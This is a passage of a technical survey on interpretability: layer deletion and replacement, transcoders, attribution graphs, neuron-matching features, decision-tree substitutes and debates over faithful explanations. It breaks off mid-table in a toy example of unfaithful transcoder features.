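|---|---|---|
| Small update | Disturb the stream with a random vector as long as the deleted update | The random vector does as little damage as the deletion |
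| Duplicated work | Delete blocks separately and together, with the updates of other later blocks held at their original values | Separate deletions do little damage, but deleting both does much more |
| Compensation by later blocks | Delete the block with later updates held at their original values, then let them respond | The damage is much greater while they are held |
| Undemanding inputs | Repeat the deletion on harder or more varied inputs | Damage appears on the new inputs |

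Researchers can distinguish duplication from compensation by deleting a block's update while holding later updates fixed. If another block already supplies the same result, that result remains in the stream. If a later block supplies it only after the deletion, holding that block's update fixed exposes the damage. Researchers can also weaken or amplify the original update by different amounts to tell a backup, which switches on only when the signal is missing, from a counterweight, which always opposes the update in proportion to its size. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's update between zero and twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition changed almost linearly, as with a counterweight.

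*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) combines random disturbances with deletions of pairs and groups of blocks in an image model. The random disturbances match the deleted update in length and position, and one version also keeps the size of each entry but flips signs at random. The comparison showed that compensation depended on what the block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

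The choice of test inputs can greatly change the result. Replacing one late block of the small DINO model with a linear map lowered accuracy by 9.10 percent on CIFAR-100 and 17.02 percent on ImageNet. Cannistraci and colleagues also found that replacing a block changed the model's final vectors less on simple datasets such as MNIST than on ImageNet. *Is One Layer Enough?* reports that deletions did more damage on one collection of tables, TabArena, than on another, PMLBmini. In the speech models described earlier, a small layer trained only on labels could nearly match one trained to imitate the whole stack, which suggests that the word-recognition task was easy.

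### Why easy replacements are weak evidence

Redundancy makes a successful replacement weaker evidence that the substitute computes the same function as the original layer, because substitutes that compute something different can also pass the test. Suppose a researcher thinks a substitute has a 50 percent chance of computing the same function, and that such a substitute passes 95 percent of the time. If 90 percent of substitutes that compute something else would also pass, success raises the probability to only 51 percent. If 5 percent of them would pass, success raises it to 95 percent.

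Deleting the layer is a simple way to estimate which case applies, since deletion leaves nothing in its place to compute the layer's function. If the network still does well, a good score with a substitute is weak evidence about what the layer computes. If deletion does serious damage and a substitute repairs most of it, as with the linear map for the seventh block of DINO-B, the substitute must reproduce something that the rest of the network needs on the tested inputs and can't supply itself.

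## What sparse substitutes show about a layer's features

A linear map can repair most of the damage from deleting a layer, but its weights are hard to interpret. Interpretability researchers therefore train transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active substitutes for MLPs. A typical transcoder for Google's language model Gemma 3 4B has 262,144 units in place of the MLP's 10,240, and about 50 of its units are active at any position. If each unit responds to one recognisable thing, people can list what the transcoder is doing with a given text, but it is harder to establish that the original layer does the same thing.

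### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each hidden unit of an MLP, usually called a neuron, has a vector of input weights that determines when it is active and a vector of output weights that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Neurons seem the natural parts to study, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes one in Gemma 3 4B that is active on "red", "transparent", "display" and "redirect".

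Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the usual explanation, superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. A layer with 10 neurons that represents each concept by a different pair can represent 45 concepts, but each neuron takes part in nine of them, so its activity alone doesn't identify any. The scheme works only if few concepts occur together, because activating the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 produces the same pattern as activating 1–3 and 2–4.

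A wider network could undo this mixing by giving each concept its own unit.

### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had proposed but not explored. Their transcoder has the same form as a simple MLP:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input. Feature i consists of row i of W_enc, its encoder vector, and column i of W_dec, its decoder vector. The encoder vector determines the feature's activation zᵢ, and the transcoder's output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

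‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active on each input. The penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose one feature with a decoder vector of length 1 has to supply a contribution of size y. If its activation is z, the loss is (y − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = y − λ/2. The activation is therefore too small by λ/2, or zero if y is less than λ/2. Many newer transcoders limit activity in other ways. TopK transcoders keep only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU transcoders set an activation to zero unless it exceeds its feature's learned threshold.

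Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, have the same two matrices as transcoders but learn to reproduce the vector they are given. They can show what a layer's output contains, whereas a transcoder also has to produce that output from the layer's input.

This makes it possible to trace a feature from input to output. Dunefsky and colleagues find the words that activate a feature in an early layer by taking the dot product of its encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the transcoder for the first MLP of the smallest GPT-2, the highest scores belonged to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it seems to respond to European surnames, mostly Polish ones. With invented numbers, and ignoring the network's rescaling of the stream, its effect on a text that contains "kowski" might be:

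1. The encoder vector's dot product with x is 3.2, and the feature's offset is −0.7. The activation is 2.5.
2. The transcoder adds 2.5 times the feature's decoder vector to the residual stream.
3. The dot product of that decoder vector with the encoder vector of a feature in a later layer is 0.4. The surname feature therefore raises the later feature's input by 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.
4. At the end of the network, the decoder vector's dot product with the output vector for some token is 0.1, which raises that token's logit directly by 0.25.

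The contribution of feature i to a later feature j is thus

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the earlier feature's decoder vector and eⱼ the later one's encoder vector. The dot product is the same for every text, and only zᵢ changes. In the original MLP, by contrast, the strength of such a connection depends on the slopes of thousands of neurons and changes with each input. An experiment on one text could establish that a Polish surname activated the later feature, but not whether an English surname would do the same. With transcoders, researchers can look up the fixed weights from both surname features. Attention heads can also carry a feature's output to other positions, in proportion to an attention weight that does depend on the text.

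To test whether people can interpret such features, Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder in Pythia-410M and 50 from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same MLP's inputs. They shuffled them, looked at the texts that activated each feature most, recorded whether they saw a pattern, and only then checked whether the feature came from the transcoder or the autoencoder.

| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
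|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 features of each kind, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger for features that seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, which made up 16 of the autoencoder's interpretable features and 6 of the transcoder's. But the test shows only that people can find patterns in a transcoder's features, and it would give the same result even if the original MLP used none of them.

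### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, extended the method to all of a model's MLPs. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here x^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of the layer's MLP output. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strong activations.

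Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations. On a prompt to name Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer, but it hid a set of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model works that way, the simpler account is wrong about the mechanism.

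The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

Ameisen and colleagues then built a replacement model by keeping the 18-layer model's attention and replacing all its MLPs with the transcoder. They tested it on tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The replacement's most likely token matched the original's about half the time. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easier tokens. Cross-layer transcoders did better than separate ones for each layer, but errors still build up from layer to layer.

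To study a particular prompt, the team therefore uses a different model, which they call the local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and make three changes to the full replacement:

- They fix every attention weight at its value in the original run.
- They fix the numbers by which the network divides the stream when it rescales it.
- At every layer and position, they add the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

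The output now matches the original's exactly, but this is not evidence that the features are right. The added error terms would produce the same match even if the transcoder always produced zero. Fixing these values makes each feature's input an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error terms. The team draws these contributions as an attribution graph and removes the ones with little influence on the prediction.

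Such a graph explains less when more of the influence passes through the error terms. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61 percent of the influence on the prediction back to the input tokens through features alone, compared with 37 percent when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. For a malware request written in scrambled upper and lower case, nearly everything at the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't explain how Claude recognised the request.

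The graphs also leave out how attention heads select the words they attend to. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made the model more likely to predict "Sally" again.

Because the match is built in, researchers have to test a graph by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path that estimated the size of the result and another that worked out its last digit, including a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When the team reversed the features for the 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the paths are separate, and the new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for the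 9 produced 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The tests therefore support the division into two paths more strongly than they support any detailed account of the arithmetic.

More general tests gave mixed results. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the team made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably with each further layer, so a graph is more reliable for the next few steps than for a long chain of them.

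### Transcoders for images and chess

Two studies from 2026 use transcoders outside language models. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) examine FLUX.1, which generates an image by removing noise in several steps. Its early blocks process the image and the words of the prompt with separate MLPs. The team trained 32 transcoders, one for each of the two MLPs in 16 of the model's 57 blocks, and gave each transcoder the number of the current step. Without that number, the transcoders for the prompt had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. At the same sparsity, the transcoders' errors were similar to or slightly lower than those of sparse autoencoders.

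Mazur and colleagues also fix attention and include error terms, so the contributions in their graphs add up exactly until they remove the weaker ones. Their usual pruning removes about nine tenths of the connections and adds about 4 percentage points to the mean relative error of the sum. They tested the graphs by changing features during generation and asking people to label the images without knowing which had been altered. The model tends to give an object a typical colour. Changing features chosen from a graph corrected this more often than changing only the feature for that colour, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time. This supports using the graphs to choose interventions, but it is weaker evidence about the whole network, since 41 blocks had no transcoders.

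*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced attention as well as MLPs in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The network treats the 64 squares as tokens. The team replaced attention with thousands of very small heads, each of which moves a single number between squares. Only a few heads are active on each square.

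Three chess players rated each unit from 1 to 5 on how consistently it responded to one thing, without knowing the unit's type. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, the sparse attention features 3.73 and the original neurons 2.05. A program can also check a feature's label against the rules of chess, which is a stricter test. In the table, precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the label, and recall is the share of squares fitting the label on which the feature is active.

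| Label of the transcoder feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square to which the program will most likely move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square from which it will most likely move | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Opponent's queen threatens checkmate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The label for the checkmate feature is wrong for a third of its activations, and the feature is inactive in nine in ten cases that fit the label. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which several narrower features each cover part of what people would describe as one concept. Ameisen and colleagues also saw feature splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model continues with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

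Lin and colleagues also studied a position in which White can give checkmate by taking a pawn with the queen. The program gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 percent. By changing features in the original network, they traced the mistake to features that seemed to give too much weight to defending a pawn, which they present as a possible explanation.

### Features that copy single neurons

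All these studies start from the view that individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be interpretable. Shabalin and Piotrowski challenge this view by comparing the weights of transcoder features with those of individual neurons.

The models they studied use gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two numbers. With gᵢ and uᵢ for the dot products of the input with the neuron's two weight vectors, called gate and up, its activation is

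aᵢ = σ(gᵢ) uᵢ

When gᵢ is large and positive, σ(gᵢ) is close to gᵢ, so

aᵢ ≈ gᵢuᵢ = ¼[(uᵢ + gᵢ)² − (uᵢ − gᵢ)²]

Strong positive activations thus depend mainly on the sum of the two weight vectors, and strong negative ones on their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for positive activations, with the sum as its encoder vector, and one for negative activations, with the difference.

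A transcoder feature counts as matching a neuron if its encoder and decoder vectors each have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the neuron's corresponding vectors. A random direction in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream would rarely reach 0.1 with any neuron in the layer, so these matches are not due to chance.

They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table gives results for seven of them, with a threshold of 0.7.

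| Model | Matching features, second half of the layers | Share of activity, first half | Share of activity, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |

Most features match no neuron, but those that do are active more than ten times as often on average. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that these matching features account for over half of all activity in late layers. With a threshold of 0.6, in layers two thirds of the way through the network, their share ranges from 38 to 83 percent and exceeds half in 7 of the 13 transcoders.

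The matching features also behave like their neurons. For the median pair, at least 97.7 percent of the time, the neuron was more active at a position where the feature was active than at one where it wasn't. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the features were active about a third as often as their neurons, so each feature responds to only some of the text that activates its neuron.

### Which features reappear in a second training run

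If a feature belongs to the layer, a transcoder that starts from different random weights should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors.

| Features in the transcoder | Recurring | Matching a neuron | Both |
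|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

At each transcoder size, about 90 percent of the features that matched neurons recurred. Of the other features, 9 percent recurred in the smallest transcoder and only about 1 percent in the largest. Making the transcoder about 30 times as wide raised the number of recurring features only from 9,800 to 22,000, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately.

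JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. In one with 262,000 features, about 13,000 matched neurons but 67,000 recurred, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which limit their claim that only neuron-matching features correspond reliably to something in the MLP. Recurrence doesn't prove that a feature belongs to the layer, though, since two runs with the same data and loss could both learn the same shortcut.

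### Which features match the layer's Jacobian

The Jacobian provides another test. In a transcoder, each active feature adds one simple matrix to it:

J_TC(x) = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the active features, where eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature i. Shabalin and Piotrowski flatten this matrix and the MLP's Jacobian into vectors and compute their cosine similarity, which they call Jacobian alignment. In Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for the neuron-matching features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features.

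The square of this similarity is the share of the MLP's Jacobian that the other matrix can account for when scaled optimally. That share is about 9 percent for the neuron-matching features and 0.25 percent for the rest. Even 9 percent is low, but a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 directions, while the stream has 2,560. Keeping only the 50 most active neurons matched or beat the transcoder in late layers, and came fairly close to the best score possible for any matrix limited to 50 directions.

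The pattern held in all six Google transcoders tested this way. The other features scored around 0.1 except in the last few layers, where they scored higher for reasons that remain unclear. Individually, they were also less aligned with the MLP than the neuron-matching features were. They help reproduce the layer's output on ordinary text but do little to match how that output responds to small changes in the input.

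### Better predictions with a worse reconstruction

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons were worse substitutes than transcoders, even after they set the weakly active neurons to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this for Gemma 3 4B. When they kept only the most active neurons, KL divergence was high and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, a worse fit than a constant would give.

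They then multiplied the output of the remaining neurons, y_k, by a trained matrix and added an offset:

ŷ = Wy_k + b

In Gemma 3 4B, the correction matrix W has 6.6 million entries per layer, while a transcoder with 262,144 features has 1.3 billion. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still had a higher FVU. Results were similar in other models. Adding a second matrix that acts on the layer's input also brought the neurons' FVU below the transcoders', but did not improve KL divergence.

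Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. This is plausible because FVU also includes errors in directions that later layers hardly use.

The comparison favours the neurons, because their correction was trained partly on KL divergence itself, while transcoders are normally trained only on reconstruction and sparsity. Training the transcoders on KL divergence too would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons. The neurons were not better overall for attribution graphs. Google's transcoders let researchers trace more of a prediction back to the input than the same number of neurons did, but TopK transcoders did not.

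### Addition, word pairs and "red"

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a published transcoder on addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which other researchers had already traced to 28 neurons in one MLP. Setting those neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 23.6 percent. In the transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that wrote to the same part of the residual stream as these neurons. Of the 87, 63 closely matched one of the neurons and 24 matched one only weakly.

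Removing the contributions of all 87 features reduced accuracy to 30.6 percent, almost as much as removing the neurons. Removing only the 63 close matches reduced it to 75.2 percent. Removing only the 24 weaker ones had no noticeable effect, but removing them along with the other 63 lowered accuracy by a further 44.6 points, so they matter once the close matches are gone. This looks like the duplicated work that single deletions do not reveal, and it makes it harder to dismiss the 24 as artifacts of incomplete training, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do.

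Transcoders separate some things that neurons mix. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they chose the feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each one most. That text contained the pair for 75.6 percent of the features and none of the neurons. The result depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen3 4B, the figure was 21.7 percent for a transcoder with a special training objective and 2.6 percent for an ordinary TopK transcoder.

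These features are easy to interpret, but the MLP may not use them. The MLP's input already contains information about both words, so a transcoder could learn to detect the pair even if the MLP doesn't.

The evidence for a "red" feature goes a little further. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in its 23rd layer are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "teddy". None means only "red". A TopK transcoder had two features that responded most strongly only to "red", and both were mixtures of a few neurons. For example, the decoder vector of one was approximately

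0.68 × "red or transparent" + 0.38 × "colours" + two smaller terms

Four neurons reproduced this vector with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the "red or transparent" neuron alone. So the feature may show how the layer combines mixed neurons into a clear concept. However, Google's transcoder for the same layer did not separate "red" in this way. On this prompt it had one feature for each of the three neurons, and the first feature still responded to both "red" and "transparent".

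A broader test suggests that neurons are most mixed when they are weakly active. An AI judge saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to decide which unit a new passage activated. With only the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder features. When the passages covered the full range of activations, neurons were noticeably harder to tell apart.

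### What may belong to the substitute

The evidence that a feature belongs to the original layer is strongest when the feature matches one of the layer's neurons, because the layer then contains nearly the same weights. Features that match neurons also recur and account for nearly all the Jacobian alignment, and removing them affects the answer in the addition test.

The features most likely to belong to the transcoder rather than to the layer are those that match no neuron and appear in only one training run. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of features that matched no neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, while the vectors of features that matched a neuron had almost no similarity to theirs. Part of what the unmatched features respond to may therefore be left over from the random start. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most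 active features had moved considerably from their starting values, including those that matched no neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also started some transcoders with encoder vectors copied from neurons, plus a little noise. These reached the same loss faster than transcoders started at random, and after training, 92 percent of their features still had an encoder similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11 percent for the random starts. Transcoders with very different features can reconstruct a layer about equally well, so we can't tell from a low error which set of features the layer uses.

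Even a substitute with the same architecture as the original layer doesn't recover every neuron. A new gated MLP trained to copy one from Gemma 3 4B had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of only 0.023, but it contained matches for 72.6 percent of the original's neurons.

Features of cross-layer transcoders may be even less faithful. In two small models, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this evidence preliminary. A feature that combines computation from several layers is also less likely to resemble a neuron in one of them, even if it is faithful, though other researchers have found signs of unfaithful cross-layer features in toy models too.

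Word-pair features, the "red" features and the 54,000 recurring features in the JumpReLU transcoder remain uncertain. A feature that matches no single neuron may still correspond to a real combination of several. Shabalin and Piotrowski's main results cover only dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text. Base models have had no further training as assistants, and dense models, unlike many of today's large models, use all their weights for every token. Their Jacobian test considers only very small changes to the input, so it could miss a feature that contributes little to the layer's slope but matters when the input changes a lot. Testing for this would require making larger changes to the original model.

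## The objection that one black box replaces another

Critics can object to layer replacement on two grounds. The substitute may be as hard to understand as the layer it replaced, as a large linear map can be. Or it may be readable but work differently from what it replaced, as Frosst and Hinton's distilled trees do, so that understanding the substitute doesn't tell researchers how the original worked.

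### Rudin's argument against explaining one model with another

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes both complaints about algorithms in courts and hospitals. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates most of what a black box does. She argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because a second model that matched the first completely would equal it, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and its users can't tell where. If the second model agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

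Rudin would object even if the two models agreed almost perfectly, because they may rely on different information. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but does not otherwise depend on race. She would call models fitted to a black box "summaries of predictions", and would build interpretable models from the start. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

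Rudin's claim that a perfect explanation would equal the original is true of what the two models compute, but not of how they are written. Two programs can give the same answer for every input when only one of them is easy to read. If researchers found a readable substitute that matched a layer perfectly, they could discard the layer, as she says, and layer replacement aims to do that. Someone who runs the altered network doesn't have to claim anything about the old layer, because the substitute now does the computing. But the substitute may work differently from the original, which matters when researchers use it to draw conclusions about the original, as they do with attribution graphs.

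Rudin's alternative is also harder to apply to language models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can write English. Her cases mostly involve tables of data with meaningful columns, where she finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages for images, though she expects engineers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

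Some philosophers answer that science has never required its models to be strictly true. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists deliberately distort their theories, a practice philosophers call idealisation. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that take up no space, yet it explains why halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. *Idealization and Explainable AI* applies the idea to explanation models, which can be false and still help people understand a system by leaving out what is unimportant. This is a good reply to "must be wrong", but it doesn't justify the linear model of COMPAS. Physicists know what the gas law omits and when the omission matters, whereas a model that relies on race when the original uses age and criminal record gives people the wrong cause. Sullivan wants to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations, which for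 a neural network requires comparing the substitute with the original's internals.

### A decision tree in place of the last layer

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, replaced the final layer of image classifiers with a decision tree. Frosst and Hinton's soft trees start from the pixels, but these "neural-backed" trees start from the vector x that the rest of the network computes. An ordinary final layer has one weight vector for each class and scores the class by its dot product with x. Wan and colleagues group the most similar weight vectors into pairs, then group the pairs, and so on until they have a tree. Each branching point gets the average of the weight vectors below it. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path:

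p(class) = Π p(next node | current node)

Suppose the dot products are 4 for cat, 2 for dog, 1 for car and 0 for truck. They average 3 for the animal branch and 0.5 for the vehicle branch, so a softmax gives the animal branch a probability of 0.92. Within that branch, cat gets 0.88, so the tree's probability for cat is 0.92 × 0.88 = 0.81. The ordinary final layer would give cat 0.83.

The swap lowers accuracy unless the network below adapts to it. Wan and colleagues therefore trained the network with an extra loss that penalizes wrong decisions along the path. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18, a residual network, on two sets of small pictures, one with 100 classes and one with 200.

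| | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Tree, no extra loss | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Tree, with extra loss | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| Ordinary final layer, with extra loss | 76.96% | 66.55% |

The tree matches or beats the original network, but so does the ordinary final layer after the same training. That layer is the fairer comparison, and the tree is 2.3 points worse than it on TinyImageNet.

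The tree also leaves nearly all of the network unexplained. It replaces only the final layer, which in a ResNet18 with ten classes has about 5,000 of the network's 11 million parameters. The other layers still turn the picture into x, and nobody can read them. Even the meanings of the tree's own decisions are uncertain. Wan and colleagues label a branching point "animal or vehicle" by looking up the classes beneath it in a dictionary of word categories, not from anything they found in the images. *SegNBDT* (2020), which extends the method, describes such labels as only hypothesised, since nothing ties the decision to the input.

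Wan and colleagues tested some labels on kinds of objects absent from the network's training data. The animal-or-vehicle decision was right for 74.8 percent of the images, compared with 66.1 percent for the ordinary network, so the label fits, but with many exceptions.

Wan and colleagues also tested the explanations on people. Each person saw explanations for three images and had to find the one that the model had misclassified. Out of 600 responses for each method, 237 were correct with the tree's decisions and 87 with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer. Guessing at random would give about 200 correct responses, so the tree helped only a little, although Wan and colleagues describe its result as nearly three times better than that of saliency maps. One reason is that the researchers hid the last decision on each path, where about 37 percent of the errors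 occur.

In another survey, people classified badly blurred pictures with the help of both models. The models always disagreed, and each was right 30 percent of the time. People sided with the tree in 312 of 600 responses and with the ordinary network in 167. Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust, but a readable explanation can make a model more persuasive without making it more reliable, and people had no good reason here to trust the tree more.

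In *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, Helm-Burger concedes that replacing the last layer with a tree leaves "quite a large black box". Helm-Burger proposes dividing the whole network into modules small enough for people to check one at a time. Helm-Burger estimates that experts can understand about 50,000 parameters well enough to rebuild them by hand, and expects this to rise to 500,000. A hypothetical model with 300 trillion parameters would need 600 million modules of that size, so Helm-Burger also wants to shrink the model about a thousandfold, to half a million modules. Checking those at one hour each would still take one person about 250 years.

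Helm-Burger suggests testing whether someone understands a module by having them write a replacement, inserting it and seeing whether the network works again. This is a sensible test, but the proposal allows more training after the swap, which could repair a replacement based on a misunderstanding. Small modules are easier to describe, but each description covers less of what the network does, and most of the difficulty may shift to understanding the connections between modules.

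### Rewriting part of an MLP in English

A transcoder is only as readable as its features, and their labels are usually short phrases that somebody wrote after looking at examples. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested whether such descriptions contain enough information to run the network. They trained a transcoder on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. They then replaced its encoder, the half that decides which features are active:

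1. A language model looks at passages that activate a feature and writes a one-sentence explanation.
2. Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, reads the explanation and a new passage, and rates how well the last token fits. Paulo and Belrose average the possible ratings, weighted by Llama's probabilities.
3. Because the ratings are far too high, they rescale them for each feature until their distribution matches that of the true activations.
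4. They keep the 32 strongest features, and the transcoder's decoder turns these into the output.

The transcoder alone raised the prediction loss to that of a Pythia model trained on a quarter of the data. When Llama simulated every feature from its written explanation, the loss matched that of a model trained on 10 to 15 percent of the data. Paulo and Belrose got about the same loss by setting the output to zero, so the explanations were almost useless as a substitute. When they simulated only a random subset of the features, the loss was higher than when they switched those features off.

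The main problem was false alarms. When a feature was inactive, Llama correctly ruled it out about 80 percent of the time. With more than 32,000 inactive features and only 32 active ones, that error rate produces about 6,500 false alarms. Even 99 percent accuracy on inactive features would produce about 330. Rescaling removes most of the false alarms but also many correct detections. So a description can be good enough for a person to recognise a feature's typical examples but still far too vague to determine when the feature is inactive.

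The result depends partly on the rescaling. When Paulo and Belrose fitted it to the true activations on the test passages, the simulated features did better than zero, but this fit used information that the explanations don't contain. They expect that a larger sample would achieve the same result without using the test passages, but the experiment already needed 327 million predictions from Llama.

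A critic can also object that Llama is itself a black box, about 50 times as large as the whole model whose encoder it simulates. Success would have shown that the sentences carry enough information for a capable reader, which is worth knowing because people can read and dispute a sentence. But it would not have made the network's computation transparent, since Llama is opaque and the decoder would still be a matrix of numbers. Researchers could test whether Llama's predictions relied on knowledge that the sentences don't contain by giving the same sentences to people or to a different language model and comparing the predictions.

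### A feature that the original layer lacks

Better descriptions would make a transcoder readable, but its features might still be ones that the original layer never used. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example in which this happens. He describes the results as very preliminary. The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input, which takes two ReLU units per number:

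|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

In the training data, each number is usually 0 and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, in about 5 percent of the data. The transcoder now learned a new feature that responds specifically to p and produces p as its output:

y → y + p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

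Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original layer gives p no special treatment, so the transcoder has memorised something that the layer hasn't. The sparsity penalty causes this, because the faithful solution needs three active features for p, one for each 1 in p, while the datapoint feature handles p by itself. Olah found that the effect depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

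A simplified version with invented weights shows what goes wrong. Take only three numbers, all zero or positive, so that the original layer just copies its input. Let the substitute compute

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and likewise for y₂ and y₃, with the last term shared by all three as the datapoint feature.

| Input | Original output | Substitute's output |
|---|---|---|
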